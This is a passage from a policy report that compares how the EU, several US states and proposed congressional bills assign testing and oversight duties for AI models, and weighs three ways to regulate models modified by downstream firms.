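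The high-risk rules cover the bank's tool for lending to people, but not a similar tool for company loans or a system for detecting financial fraud. The bank's tool could also be exempt if it is in use before December 2027, when the rules start to apply. Banking, data protection and discrimination law would still apply, and a supervisor could use these laws to ask for test results.

Much will depend on the national authorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the August 2025 deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

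### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and how they use outside evaluators. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Before releasing a new model, these developers must also publish a summary of their assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators.

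The law doesn't require an outside test, so a developer could comply even if it wrote that it makes little use of third parties. But it must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. These rules make it easier to catch a developer that violates its own framework than one whose framework commits it to too little.

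New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its sponsors and the governor agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law, so it also relies on published frameworks and the developer's own tests. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. If the office can hire qualified staff, it should be better able to understand a technical framework than a general prosecutor.

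Colorado regulates applications. Its 2024 AI law would have required deployers to assess the impact of high-risk systems and run risk-management programmes. In 2026, before those duties took effect, the state replaced the law with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. Under the new law, developers of systems that help to make important decisions, such as on loans or jobs, must tell deployers about the systems' intended uses and limitations. Deployers must tell people about the system, explain unfavourable decisions and offer human review. Neither has a general duty to test. Both have a reason to test because the law divides fault between them in discrimination cases, but a biased system may still go unnoticed until somebody it turned down complains.

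A bank that adapted a model for lending in Colorado would therefore have fewer testing duties under AI law than one in the EU. Federal laws against discrimination in lending would still apply to the Colorado bank.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI, none of which has passed. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). All three would set up evaluations and a regulator within the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

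The bills differ most in what happens before a release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could stop a model without any rule specifying in advance what a safe model must achieve. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. That would give an outsider a say in the release decision, which customers and most evaluators lack today.

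The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would resemble METR's team at Anthropic, but would be there by law rather than with the company's consent. The draft would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. Most of it would take effect after 18 months.

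| Law or proposal | Who tests | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it has signed the code | The AI Office |
| EU, high-risk applications | The provider; the deployer monitors | National authorities, and notified bodies for some products |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | The attorney general; the emergency office receives incident reports |
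| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Nobody has a general duty to test | The attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Evaluations under a new federal regulator | The regulator, which could block a model |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Evaluations under a new federal regulator | The regulator, which would approve advanced models before release |
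| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Evaluations that include government staff inside companies | The regulator, which could block a model |

All three proposals concern frontier AI. They would do little to help a hospital or bank find out whether its own application works, and they don't fill the gap left by cheap modifications of models already on sale.

### Three ways to regulate modified models

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with modifications by downstream firms. A government could regulate them directly, make the original developers limit the risk, or rely on negligence law and voluntary guidance.

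Regulating downstream firms lets an authority act against whoever made the dangerous change. The authority could require these firms to register, update the model's documentation, test the modified model and report incidents. The main objection is that there are too many firms to regulate easily. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models in 2025, many of them modified versions of others. If 1% needed a 75-hour test, the testing would take 675,000 hours, or a year's work for 450 people. The cost would fall hardest on small firms, and some would leave the market or ignore the law. A firm that can modify a model only through the developer's interface might also lack the access needed to test it properly.

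The second approach avoids most of these costs because there are few original developers. They could test how badly further training can weaken a model, watch how customers train it, vet those customers and forbid certain changes. They could also leave enough of a safety margin that a model stays acceptable after the modifications they expect. Some developers already do several of these things.

But developers can't foresee every modification, and many of the controls don't work once the weights are public. Williams and colleagues point to the EU's rules on chemicals used in explosives, which require suppliers to check that buyers have a legitimate purpose. Unlike a chemical supplier, which can refuse the next order, a developer can't take back a model that has been downloaded. A developer that answers for its customers' changes to a hosted model may control them too tightly, by banning useful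 changes or keeping records of everything the customers do. The authority also couldn't act directly against a firm that evaded the controls, and a developer might set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids its main business to do.

Negligence law and guidance add no new regulatory duties, and courts can deal with dangers that legislators didn't foresee. Guidance would also let a government try out requirements before making them compulsory. However, courts act only after someone is harmed, and the victim may be unable to prove which change caused the harm. The EU's new product liability rules make proof easier, but not for every kind of loss. Firms with little money or bad intentions are the least likely to follow voluntary guidance.

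Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now and require original developers to consider likely modifications when they assess their models. They say governments should regulate downstream firms only if harm from modified models persists, and then only a few of them. The rules would cover a firm that had modified a regulated model and either had knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to believe that the risk might now be unacceptable. The firm would have to register and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce it.

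This targets dangerous changes much better than the one-third rule, since removing the safeguards would count however little computation it took. But it depends on what the firm knows. A bank that accidentally weakened a model's refusals and never checked might have no specific reason to believe anything was wrong. Similarly, TÜV Rheinland had no evidence against PIP's breast implants because it hadn't looked for any.

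Aviation deals with this by requiring anyone who makes a major modification to a certified aircraft to test how it affects the whole aircraft, while minor changes face lighter requirements. For AI, the least burdensome version would be a fixed set of safety questions that the developer supplies with the model and the downstream firm runs before and after it trains the model further. Williams and colleagues already want developers to provide or recommend such tests, though only as voluntary guidance. If the tests were compulsory for regulated models, they would take most firms a few hours, and a firm whose model had started to answer questions it used to refuse could no longer claim it had no reason to investigate further.
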